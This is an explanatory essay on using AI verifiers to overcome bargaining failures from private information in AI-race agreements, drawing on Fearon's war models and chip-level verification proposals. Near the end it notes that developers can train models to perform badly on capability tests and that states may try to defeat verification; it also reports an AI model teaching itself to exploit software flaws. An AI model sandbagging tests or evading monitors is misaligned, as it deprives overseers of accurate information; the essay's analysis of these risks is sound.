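# AI verification as a remedy for bargaining failures caused by private information

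## Why two sides can miss a deal that both would prefer

A bargaining failure occurs when two parties end up in a costly conflict although some settlement would have left both better off. One of the main causes is private information, which is something one side knows about itself that the other cannot observe, such as how strong it is. AI verification is a proposed remedy. An AI system, the AI verifier, would examine one side's confidential evidence and tell the other side only the answer to a question both had agreed on beforehand, such as whether a company's use of computing power stayed under a limit.

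The proposal matters now because many people at the leading AI developers say they want the option to slow down, and no agreement gives them that option. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that by September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that development needs to slow. Competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump were still obstacles.

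Rivals in this position know only part of each other's capabilities. Satellite pictures give a fair idea of a country's data-centre capacity. The algorithms running inside and the abilities of unreleased models are far harder to judge from a distance, according to the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. This private information could prevent a deal. Judging whether it does requires understanding how hidden facts can stop two sensible parties from agreeing, and the clearest account of that comes from the study of war.

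### The puzzle and the bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides go to war when both know beforehand that fighting will take lives and money. Once the war has ended, both can see that they would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome at the start, without those losses.

Fearon argued that most earlier explanations of war did not address why states fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer. The absence of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose such an expensive way to settle a dispute. It is also not enough to say that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose, because a settlement might have given both even more.

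The argument is easy to put in symbols. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*. Conflict is then worth *p* − *a* to A, so A prefers any settlement that gives it a larger share than that. Conflict is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B prefers any settlement in which A's share is below *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to conflict whenever A's share lies between

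*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This interval, the bargaining range, runs from A's chance of winning minus A's cost to A's chance of winning plus the rival's cost. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total that conflict would destroy. A lopsided balance of power moves the range towards one end but does not close it.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the full amount, and each pays $20. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each side ($50 minus $20), so both would prefer any whole-dollar split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

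The costs in the formula are relative to the value of the prize. If two countries expect the same damage from a war, the one that cares more about the disputed territory has the lower cost. That country is usually said to have more resolve, meaning that it will bear more cost before giving way. "Conflict" can mean an unrestrained technology race, sabotage or a counter-build-up as well as war, provided that it leaves the two sides with less between them than a deal would. This condition needs checking for a race, because a developer that profits while racing may have a very small net cost. If the two sides' net costs sum to zero, there is no missed deal to explain.

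Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, none of which he thought especially strong. The sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize or nothing to getting half of it for certain. And the prize must be divisible, so that some available settlement falls within the range that both sides prefer to fighting.

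### Making an offer to a rival of unknown strength

If the range always exists, rational parties must sometimes fail to find it or to agree on a point within it. If each side in the $100 example is certain that it would win, each values conflict at $80 and will accept nothing less. The two demands add up to $160, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

To explain how two rational parties could get into that state, Fearon borrowed the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should agree on how likely it is. If their estimates of victory differ, at least one side must know something the other does not. A government knows more than its rivals about its own weapons, its plans and its population's patience for a long war. Doubts about resolve also come from private information, since only the government itself knows how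 much it cares.

The following example shows how private information can lead to conflict even when neither side makes a mistake. Two sides, a leader and a laggard that is behind it, dispute a prize worth 100, and conflict would cost each of them 10. A weak laggard has a 30% chance of winning a conflict, so conflict is worth 20 to it (30 minus 10). A strong laggard has a 60% chance, so conflict is worth 50 to it (60 minus 10). The laggard knows whether it is weak or strong, but the leader knows only that there is a 40% chance it is strong. The leader makes a single offer, and if the laggard refuses it, conflict follows.

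Only two offers make sense. An offer of 20 is just enough for a weak laggard, and 50 is just enough for a strong one, assuming a laggard accepts when it is indifferent. Anything in between gives a weak laggard more than it needs, and a strong one would still reject it.

| Leader offers | If the laggard is weak (chance 0.6) | If the laggard is strong (chance 0.4) | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
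| 20 | Accepts; leader keeps 80 | Refuses; conflict is worth 30 to the leader | 60 |
| 50 | Accepts; leader keeps 50 | Accepts; leader keeps 50 | 50 |

In the top row, the leader expects 30 from conflict with a strong laggard, because its 40% chance of winning is worth 40 and conflict costs it 10. The low offer therefore gives the leader an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, while the safe offer gives it 50. So the leader makes the low offer, and conflict follows whenever the laggard is strong, which is 40% of the time. Each conflict destroys 20, counting both sides' costs, so the expected loss is 8.

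The leader knows the odds and takes a risk that is favorable on average, so conflict can occur without anyone miscalculating. Yet in every such conflict, there was a split both sides would have preferred.

The leader does better on average with the low offer whenever the chance of a strong laggard is below 0.6, so the result does not depend on the exact figure of 0.4. If *q* is that chance, the low offer earns the leader an average of 80(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 80 − 50*q*, which exceeds the 50 from the safe offer when *q* is below 0.6. Put another way, the low offer gains the leader 30 against a weak laggard and loses it 20 against a strong one, because conflict leaves the leader with 30 when it could have kept 50. The threshold falls as conflict becomes more costly. If each side's cost were 25 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.375, and a leader facing a 0.4 chance of a strong laggard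 would make the safe offer.

Fearon proved a more general version in which the side making the demand is unsure of the other side's cost of fighting, which can take any value in a range. If it asks for slightly more, it gains the extra amount in every case where the other side still gives way. Where the larger demand makes the other side fight, it loses the share it would have had and also bears the costs of war. It raises its demand until the expected gain from asking for more equals the expected loss. If its own costs of fighting are small enough, that demand always carries some risk of war.

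The leader's freedom to name its terms is partly to blame, and a different procedure might do better. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out what any bargaining procedure could achieve if either side may still reject a settlement and fight. They found that a procedure which never ends in conflict must give every type of a country the same settlement on average, since a type that did worse would copy the behaviour of one that did better. In the example, a strong laggard will not take less than 50, so a weak one must also get 50, and the leader keeps 50. Fighting a laggard of unknown strength is worth 60 − 30*q* to the leader, so it will accept an even split only if *q* is at least one third. At 0.4, an arbitrator who proposed 50/50 could keep the peace, but the leader has no reason to invite one because it earns 60 on average by gambling. If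 *q* were below one third, no arbitrator and no sequence of offers and counter-offers could rule out conflict.

Uncertainty about resolve is less of an obstacle to a deal than uncertainty about strength. Suppose everyone agreed that the leader would win 70% of the time, and only the laggard's cost of conflict were in doubt. Every type of laggard would then prefer a 70/30 split to fighting, because it would get the share it could expect from fighting and avoid the cost, whatever that cost is. Fey and Ramsay conclude that doubt about an opponent's costs can be fairly harmless in peace negotiations, while doubt about its strength makes a guaranteed peace much harder to reach. But a leader that makes its own take-it-or-leave-it offer may gamble on the laggard's resolve just as it gambles on the laggard's strength, as happens in Fearon's model.

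### Why the laggard cannot just say that it is strong

The obvious way out is to talk. A strong laggard could announce its strength, the leader would offer 50, and nobody would fight.

But suppose the leader did offer 50 to any laggard that called itself strong and 20 to any other. A weak laggard would then get 50 for claiming to be strong and 20 for being honest, so it would gain 30 by lying and face no penalty. Both types therefore claim to be strong, and the leader learns nothing. It still puts the chance that the laggard is strong at 0.4, so it goes back to offering 20. A strong laggard that has told the truth gets the low offer and fights. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that speakers lose nothing by making and that nobody can check. The gain from overstating or understating one's private information to get better terms is the incentive to misrepresent. This incentive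 separates Fearon's explanation from the older idea that wars start through ignorance, because two sides that were only ignorant could solve the problem by talking.

Fearon's proof extends this to any number of types and any set of statements. If two statements led to different demands, every type willing to accept a deal would choose the statement that brought the milder demand. The harsher demand would then reach only opponents certain to reject it, and the side making demands can always do better by asking for less. So it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the opponent had said nothing. Fearon showed this for cases where the demanding side does not choose at random among demands, and conjectured that it holds more widely. There are known exceptions in other settings. Cheap talk can convey that a party is serious about negotiating, and parties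 who expect to deal with each other repeatedly may have a reputation for honesty to protect.

States can back their statements with actions that carry a burden or risk, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break at home. Such a signal informs the other side only if a weaker state would not find it worth sending. In the example, a weak laggard would have to lose more by sending the signal than the 30 it could gain by passing for strong. The actions that best meet this test often bring a real risk of war, because a resolute state fears that risk less than an irresolute one does. These signals therefore bring back some of the danger they were supposed to remove.

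The crisis of July 1914 is Fearon's main example of private information about resolve. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government could not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was accurate but made little impression in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia would talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how far Germany had backed Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have understood until 29 July that a stronger warning was needed.

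Fearon used the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to illustrate private information about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own largely untested army. Most historians who have looked closely think that the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

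Disclosure faced two separate obstacles. Russia might not have believed the claim, and even if it had believed every word, the disclosure itself would have changed the balance of power it described. Hard evidence, which a side can withhold but cannot fake, would remove only the first obstacle.

The historical evidence that hidden information causes bargaining to fail is weaker for information about strength than for information about resolve, as Fearon acknowledged. If hidden capabilities often mattered, leaders in a crisis should take a rival's firmness as a sign that the rival is stronger than they had thought, and lower their own estimate of victory. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He allowed that disagreements about power may owe more to bounded rationality, with analysts reaching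 different conclusions from the same complicated facts. Where that is the cause, sharing the facts will help less than the model predicts, because the two sides may still disagree about what the facts imply.

### Promises that will not hold, and prizes that will not divide

Private information is one of two mechanisms that Fearon thought could explain war between rational states. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails, even if nothing is hidden, because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it. He pictured two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Both know all of this, but there is no sheriff to enforce a peaceful deal, and neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to retaliate later, because the first betrayal kills. An advantage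 from striking first narrows the bargaining range. With costs of 10 each on a prize of 100, no peaceful split can hold without outside enforcement once A's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when A strikes first than when B does. Robert Powell later showed that a change in relative power over time can have a similar effect.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, draw the same distinction for a case in which the United States tries to reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They write that if complete information about motives and capabilities would be enough to avert a preventive war, the problem is purely informational. If the United States would have an incentive to go back on its word, information is not enough, and something must change its later options or payoffs. They also note that the two problems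 can overlap in practice. A signal of good intentions often also helps deter a later breach, because the country that sent it now has a reputation to lose.

Fearon considered a third explanation and gave it less weight. Some prizes seem impossible to share, like a throne that only one prince can occupy, and if no available settlement falls inside the bargaining range, even fully informed and trustworthy parties might fight. The logic is sound, but Fearon doubted that many disputes are like this. Most involve several issues at once, so a loss on one can be set against a gain on another. One side can also pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody proposed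 that two candidates alternate on the Spanish throne. Fearon attributed this to convention and domestic politics, which would have made the idea unworkable, rather than to anything inherent in a throne.

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* extends the point about lotteries to parties whose goals are entirely incompatible. Even they should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight, unless each values the other's losses for their own sake. With the numbers used earlier, a leader that knows the laggard is weak could agree to a lottery that gives the leader a 70% chance of the whole prize. This matches the leader's chance of winning a conflict, and each side saves the 10 that the conflict would cost it.

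A lottery can still fail after the draw. A weak laggard that loses gets nothing, while conflict is still worth 20 to it, so it would rather fight unless something binds it to the result. The obstacle is then commitment, and has little to do with whether the prize can be divided. Fearon read the Winter War of 1939 in a similar way. Finland could easily have handed over some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, but it refused because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more.

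## Finding out what is blocking an AI agreement

If Fearon was right about the talks over the Finnish islands, no inspector could have saved them, and an AI verifier would be equally useless to rivals whose deal is failing because of a commitment problem. Anyone proposing a verifier should first find out what is blocking the agreement, starting by fitting the AI rivalry to the bargaining model.

### The rivalry in the model's terms

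AI rivals are dividing the economic and military influence that advanced AI will bring. They can't split it directly, as they could $100, but a limit on computing power or on the pace of development divides it indirectly by determining who stays ahead and by how much. Experts disagree about how much influence is at stake. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argued that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade one that could still destroy some of the invader's cities with nuclear weapons.

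Conflict here is mainly the race itself, which is already under way and continues if nobody agrees, whereas a war begins when talks break down. The costs of the race include the money rivals spend to keep up and the accidents, sabotage or war that haste makes more likely. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while outside testers now typically got between a few days and a few weeks. Racing also brings in money, which lowers its net cost. Huamani and Chan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026.

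Outsiders can use more than satellite pictures to estimate a rival's computing power. According to Brundage, rough estimates are easier because a few firms make the most advanced chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the progress that matters happens in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble assessing it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, add that the way a state deploys its AI can reveal military weaknesses.

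| Subject | What a rival can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip supply, construction, electricity use | Who really controls a data centre, which may stand in another country |
| Use of that power | Very little from outside | Whether the work is civilian or military, permitted or forbidden |
| Algorithms and data | Published research | Unpublished methods that get more out of the same chips, and training data |
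| Models | Released models and published evaluations | Unreleased models |
| Plans | Public statements | Where and how a state means to deploy its systems |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model shows how much outsiders can miss about an AI system's capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that this unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Satellite pictures of a data centre would not have revealed this ability.

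Rivals keep secrets even in disputes that they settle, so the secrecy around AI is weak evidence that private information is blocking an agreement.

### Is there a shared interest in restraint?

The easiest check is whether both sides would gain from restraint. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advised analysts who observe a conflict to look for what game theorists call Deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to act on a mutual interest. In Deadlock, at least one side would rather both raced than both held back, so there is nothing to negotiate.

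The leader and laggard from the earlier example can end up in this position if racing is profitable enough. Suppose the leader earns 12 from the race on top of its chance of winning the prize of 100, while the laggard still loses 10. Against a weak laggard, the race is worth 82 to the leader (70 plus 12) and 20 to the laggard. These add up to 102, so no division of the 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from racing. Proof of the laggard's strength would not help, because against a strong laggard the values are 52 and 50, which also add up to 102.

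Commentators more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Anthropic's view of a pause by one company fits this description. The newspaper Dawn reported in June 2026 that Anthropic thought such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else.

Calling an AI race a prisoner's dilemma implies that both countries would be better off if both paused, which needs checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the label to a model in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A country that pauses alone loses security for any positive ψ. But two evenly matched countries gain from pausing together only if ψ is above 1, meaning that each minds a gain by the rival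 more than it values an equal gain of its own. If ψ is 0.5, for example, two countries with a capability of 10 each score 5, but each would score only 3 if both had stopped at 6, so both would rather race. When ψ is below 1, a shared interest in pausing has to come from something outside the formula, most obviously the danger that racing poses to both countries.

How strongly governments believe in that danger therefore matters a great deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that feared such a war accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found too expensive or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. The paper assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as people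 feared nuclear war in the 1960s, so it isn't evidence that they do.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In their July letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), the employees took the wish to slow down for granted and blamed a lack of "technical and governance tools". The United States and China found one common interest in September, when they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but such a channel doesn't require either country to slow down. In December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed an American pause unless it was part of a global one that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying, as reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The chances could be low because China would see no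 benefit in a pause or because it would not trust the other side to observe one, and verification could help only in the second case.

### Would both sides sign if they knew everything?

Two rivals can both want restraint and still reject a particular treaty. Games like the prisoner's dilemma do little to explain this, because the players choose only whether to cooperate, on terms that are already fixed. Fearon made this objection in 1998, according to notes on Oye's essay at adambrown.info. He added that the prospect of a long relationship helps to enforce a deal but can also make each side hold out longer for better terms.

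So the next check is whether both sides would sign these particular terms if every relevant fact were common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The check assumes that disclosure itself does no harm. The leader and laggard with costs of 10 each pass if the terms match the laggard's strength. A draft treaty that gave the leader 80 would fail if the laggard were strong. A verifier could still help by convincing the leader that it has to redraft the terms, but it could not make the existing draft acceptable.

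### Would both sides keep the deal?

The remaining check is whether each side fears that its rival will cheat in secret after signing or that it will break the deal openly as soon as it benefits from doing so. These fears are easy to confuse. Secret cheating is a reasonable worry in AI, and the threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. The test is whether both sides would comply if each could watch everything the other did. If they would, the problem is what they cannot see, but if one would still break the deal, they have a commitment problem.

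Whether verification is enough to secure an agreement depends largely on what each side wants most. In what Oye calls Stag Hunt, a player prefers mutual cooperation to any other outcome and defects only for fear that the others will. Proof that a rival is holding back would be enough to persuade a developer with those preferences to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer with the same proof still does better by racing, unless its rival can respond in a way that makes cheating unprofitable. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Such policies would suit companies in a Stag Hunt, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could have adopted them too.

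*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate the temptation to cheat. A state that breaks the deal restarts the race with a better chance of winning, but both sides lose the reduction in risk from the deal. If the prize is worth 100 and the lower risk is worth 10 to each side, a state gains by cheating when this raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Fast detection keeps the head start small if the other side can also respond fast.

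The time available to respond to a breach can shrink even while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Both gain from mutual restraint, but each could gain more by advancing in secret. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it began. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Deterring a breach takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth to the two countries. In this model, a better verifier can lengthen the deal without making it permanent. Halving the price of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the beginning.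 Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate real countries.

Verification alone could resolve a failure to agree if both sides want restraint, would sign if they had all the facts, and would comply if their actions were visible. In that case, the obstacle is a lack of information. A deal that doesn't meet all three conditions may still need a verifier, as Gan's pause does, but it also needs something a verifier cannot provide.

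### The disagreement over which obstacle matters most

Kreps thinks the main danger is ambiguity. She assumed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, was 15 to 30 years away. She worries most about the years before it arrives, because governments will be unsure what their rivals can do and what would provoke them. States that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst. She cites 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore prefer fast, open progress, with published evaluations and visible use of computing power, to slow progress in secret. If she is right, verification addresses the central problem. But she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage.

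Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He warned that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas past arms-control agreements took years to negotiate and prepare. He also wants verification, but together with common safety standards and strong incentives to comply, so he sees hidden facts as only part of the obstacle. Developments since then fit his timetable better than hers. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A shorter period of ambiguity leaves less time for miscalculation, but it also means the balance of power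 shifts faster under any deal.

Karl Mueller, a specialist in deterrence, puts more weight on what leaders believe than on how fast AI is advancing. A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival may consider a preventive attack even if the expectation is wrong. He suggests that China's leaders, on the other hand, might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it themselves, and so may see little to gain from a pause. Some of these beliefs concern things nobody knows yet, such as how much military power AGI would bring. A verifier can pass on only what one side's evidence contains, and developers do not always know what their own systems can do. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI, but he admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

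Experiments give some support to those who stress shifting power. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory bargaining to test private information and the commitment problem separately as causes of conflict. Introducing a commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek then examined Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War and found that they fit the experimental result on commitment. Private information may still cause conflict in general, because this comparison covered only settings where power was already shifting, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no effect. Shifting power is the relevant condition for AI, however, if Brundage is even roughly right about speed.

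*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that informational explanations account poorly for long conflicts. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon himself had observed that after a few years of war each side usually understands the other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, so something else must keep them fighting. This objection is weaker for an AI race because, although fighting reveals an army's strength, a developer gains a new secret with every model it trains, so private information could last as long as the race.

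Powell's other complaint applies more directly to AI. Standard informational models assume that rivals who knew everything would always settle, which he thought gave a strange picture of the approach to war in 1939. Britain had made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that he wanted more than it would ever give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Learning more about the opponent had made war more likely. Negotiators can watch for the same pattern in talks over AI. If a government becomes less willing to sign as it learns more about its rival's capabilities and aims, further disclosure is unlikely to produce a deal.

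## What an AI verifier adds to a negotiation

Where more disclosure would produce a deal, an AI verifier has to let the laggard convince a rival of its strength without revealing the source of that strength, something Japan could not do in 1904.

### From claim to verdict

The two sides first agree on a claim that is either true or false, such as "the laggard has trained no model with more than X operations". They also agree on which records are relevant, which software will judge them and what it may report. The laggard then feeds its records to the software on machines that neither side can secretly alter. The leader receives the verdict, and the operators erase everything else, including the copy of the AI system that read the records. This is one advantage of using AI, since a human inspector would remember what was in the records. Even a one-word verdict reveals some information, though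 much less than the records would.

The leader in a race wants to know the laggard's chance of winning, but no record contains that information, so the parties must carefully choose a claim about something measurable that tracks it, such as computing power or a test score. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about treaties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Proof that a model scored below a set level on a risk test does not show that the test and the level address the danger that worried the signatories.

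The records also have to be hard evidence, meaning that the laggard can't fabricate them. Otherwise, even a very capable AI verifier could reach the wrong conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. That processor would sign its reports with a secret key, and any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the key so that nobody could use it to forge reports. Reports from many chips could be combined to show that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. The designs would be open source so that rival states could examine them first. An AI verifier could then use the device's reports as evidence.

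### What a mediator can do without evidence

A mediator and a verifier both learn something from one side in confidence and tell the other side only part of it, but a mediator who has no evidence can pass on only what the parties choose to say. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) found that the parties' incentive to lie to such a mediator cancels any advantage of having one. The parties could reach any outcome the mediator can bring about by talking to each other directly.

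To see why, suppose that in the offer example a mediator privately asks the laggard whether it is strong and then gives the leader a hint, however vague. The leader will raise its offer from 20 to 50 only if the hint raises the probability that the laggard is strong from 40% to at least 60%. That requires a hint that is at least 2.25 times as likely after a report of strength as after a report of weakness. But then a weak laggard is more likely to get 50 if it reports that it is strong, so the leader can't rely on the hint, and conflict still occurs 40% of the time.

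*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2011) found that when both sides have private information, a mediator lowers the chance of conflict, compared with direct talks, if conflict is intense or the uncertainty is large. The mediator deliberately recommends terms that don't make it certain that a party is weak, because a strong opponent that knew this would hold out for more. A weak party can therefore admit its weakness to the mediator in confidence and lose less by doing so. It also has a reason to be honest, because exaggerating its strength would increase its risk of a fight.

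These results are compatible because they compare the mediator with different alternatives. Hörner and colleagues compare it with simple forms of direct talk, in which a party can't share information in confidence, while Fey and Ramsay ask whether any form of direct talk could do as well. In practice, the parties may not be able to arrange a conversation elaborate enough to match a discreet mediator, and then the mediator is useful. In the offer example, where only the laggard has a secret and the leader sets the terms, the mediator's discretion doesn't help.

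In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) describe another case in which a mediator helps, by going back and forth between the parties and helping each discover what a settlement is worth to it. The parties always reach an efficient settlement. This kind of mediation would suit rivals who are unsure of their own position, but the laggard in the example already knows whether it is strong.

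An outsider can do more if it contributes something of its own, such as money. Fey and Ramsay (2011) showed that subsidies from a third country can make a peaceful settlement possible where none was before. If the chance of a strong laggard were 0.2 instead of 0.4, conflict would be worth 54 on average to the leader and 50 to a strong laggard. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 could guarantee peace, but a third country could close the gap by adding 4.

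Another possibility is that mediators help by supplying information. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, which combines a model with statistics on past conflicts, concludes that they succeed mainly by providing information about the least each side would accept. It finds that mediation aimed at this kind of uncertainty worked better than other outside intervention, including coercion, and that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones. Some of that success may come from the kinds of dispute that attract mediators. Still, the finding fits the theory if the successful mediators had information beyond what the parties told them, as an AI verifier would be designed to have.

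### How a verdict changes the offer

Suppose the verifier can tell without error whether the laggard is strong. The leader offers 50 if the verdict is "strong" and 20 if it is "weak", and the laggard accepts either way. The chance of conflict falls from 40% to zero, and the leader's average rises from 60 to 68.

Now suppose the verdict is right 90% of the time for each type. In 100 negotiations with 40 strong laggards and 60 weak ones, the verifier would correctly label 36 of the strong laggards and mislabel 6 of the weak ones, giving 42 "strong" verdicts. The chance that a laggard labeled "strong" is strong is therefore 36 out of 42, or 86%. That is well above the 60% at which the leader prefers the safe offer, so it offers 50 and there is no conflict. The other 58 verdicts are "weak", and 4 of those are mistakes. The leader offers 20, knowing there is a 7% chance the laggard is strong.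 The 4 strong laggards refuse, so conflict occurs in 4% of all negotiations.

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these results:

| Accuracy of the verdict | Chance the laggard is strong after "strong" | Offer after "strong" | Conflict | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | – | 40% | 60 |
| 60% | 50% | 20 | 40% | 60 |
| 70% | 61% | 50 | 12% | 60.2 |
| 90% | 86% | 50 | 4% | 65.4 |
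| 100% | 100% | 50 | 0% | 68 |

A verifier that is less than about 69% accurate is useless here, because the leader prefers to gamble even after a verdict of "strong". Just above that threshold, conflict drops to about 12%, although the leader gains almost nothing. The leader acts on the accuracy it believes the verifier has, so if it believes a 90% accurate verifier is only 60% accurate, it will keep offering 20.

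Mislabelling a strong laggard as weak, which leads to conflict, does more harm than mislabelling a weak one as strong, which still leads to a deal but makes the leader pay 30 more than it had to. A verifier that recognised every strong laggard could mislabel 40% of weak ones as strong and still prevent all conflict. Above about 44%, the leader would stop believing a verdict of "strong". A weak laggard gains 30 by being labelled strong, so it will look for ways to cause that mistake, and a verifier that did well on cooperative test subjects might do much worse on a laggard determined to fool it.

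A yes-or-no verdict is enough in this example because the leader is choosing between only two offers. Knowing how many chips the laggard has, or how it trains its models, would not change either offer. A verdict can be enough without identifying the laggard's exact type. Suppose there is also a middling laggard, which has a 45% chance of winning and values conflict at 35, and that all three types are equally likely. With no verifier, the leader does best by offering 35, and a strong laggard refuses. If the verifier reports only whether the laggard is strong, the leader offers 50 after a yes. After a no, it offers 35 and keeps 65 for certain, which beats the average of 62.5 it would get by offering 20 and sometimes fighting. All three types accept, although the leader doesn't learn whether a laggard that isn't strong is weak or middling.

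The question put to the verifier has to separate laggards that would otherwise get the wrong offer. If the verifier confirmed only that the laggard owned some advanced chips, and both weak and strong laggards did, the leader would still see a 40% chance that the laggard was strong.

### What the proposals would confirm

Most recent proposals are designed to confirm compliance with a limit, although some could also confirm strength. The chip devices that Petrie and colleagues describe could show that a particular set of chips had not been used to train any model above a given size, that the chips were in a rough location, or that a model had scored below a ceiling on a capability test. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, a verifier would first check that the declared uses of large computing clusters were as described, and then that there were no undeclared uses. Software that reads confidential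 files cannot do the second check alone, because it includes looking for secret data centres, which send no records to anybody. Baker and colleagues therefore combine security features in chips and outside monitoring devices with whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

Much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until much more research is done. The human methods need less preparation, but they work less well when the people involved in a violation are loyal or good at lying. Capability tests can also fail, because a developer can train a model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem and say it is also hard to prove that no such training took place while preserving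 privacy. The 90% in the example will remain an assumption until someone tries to fool a working system.

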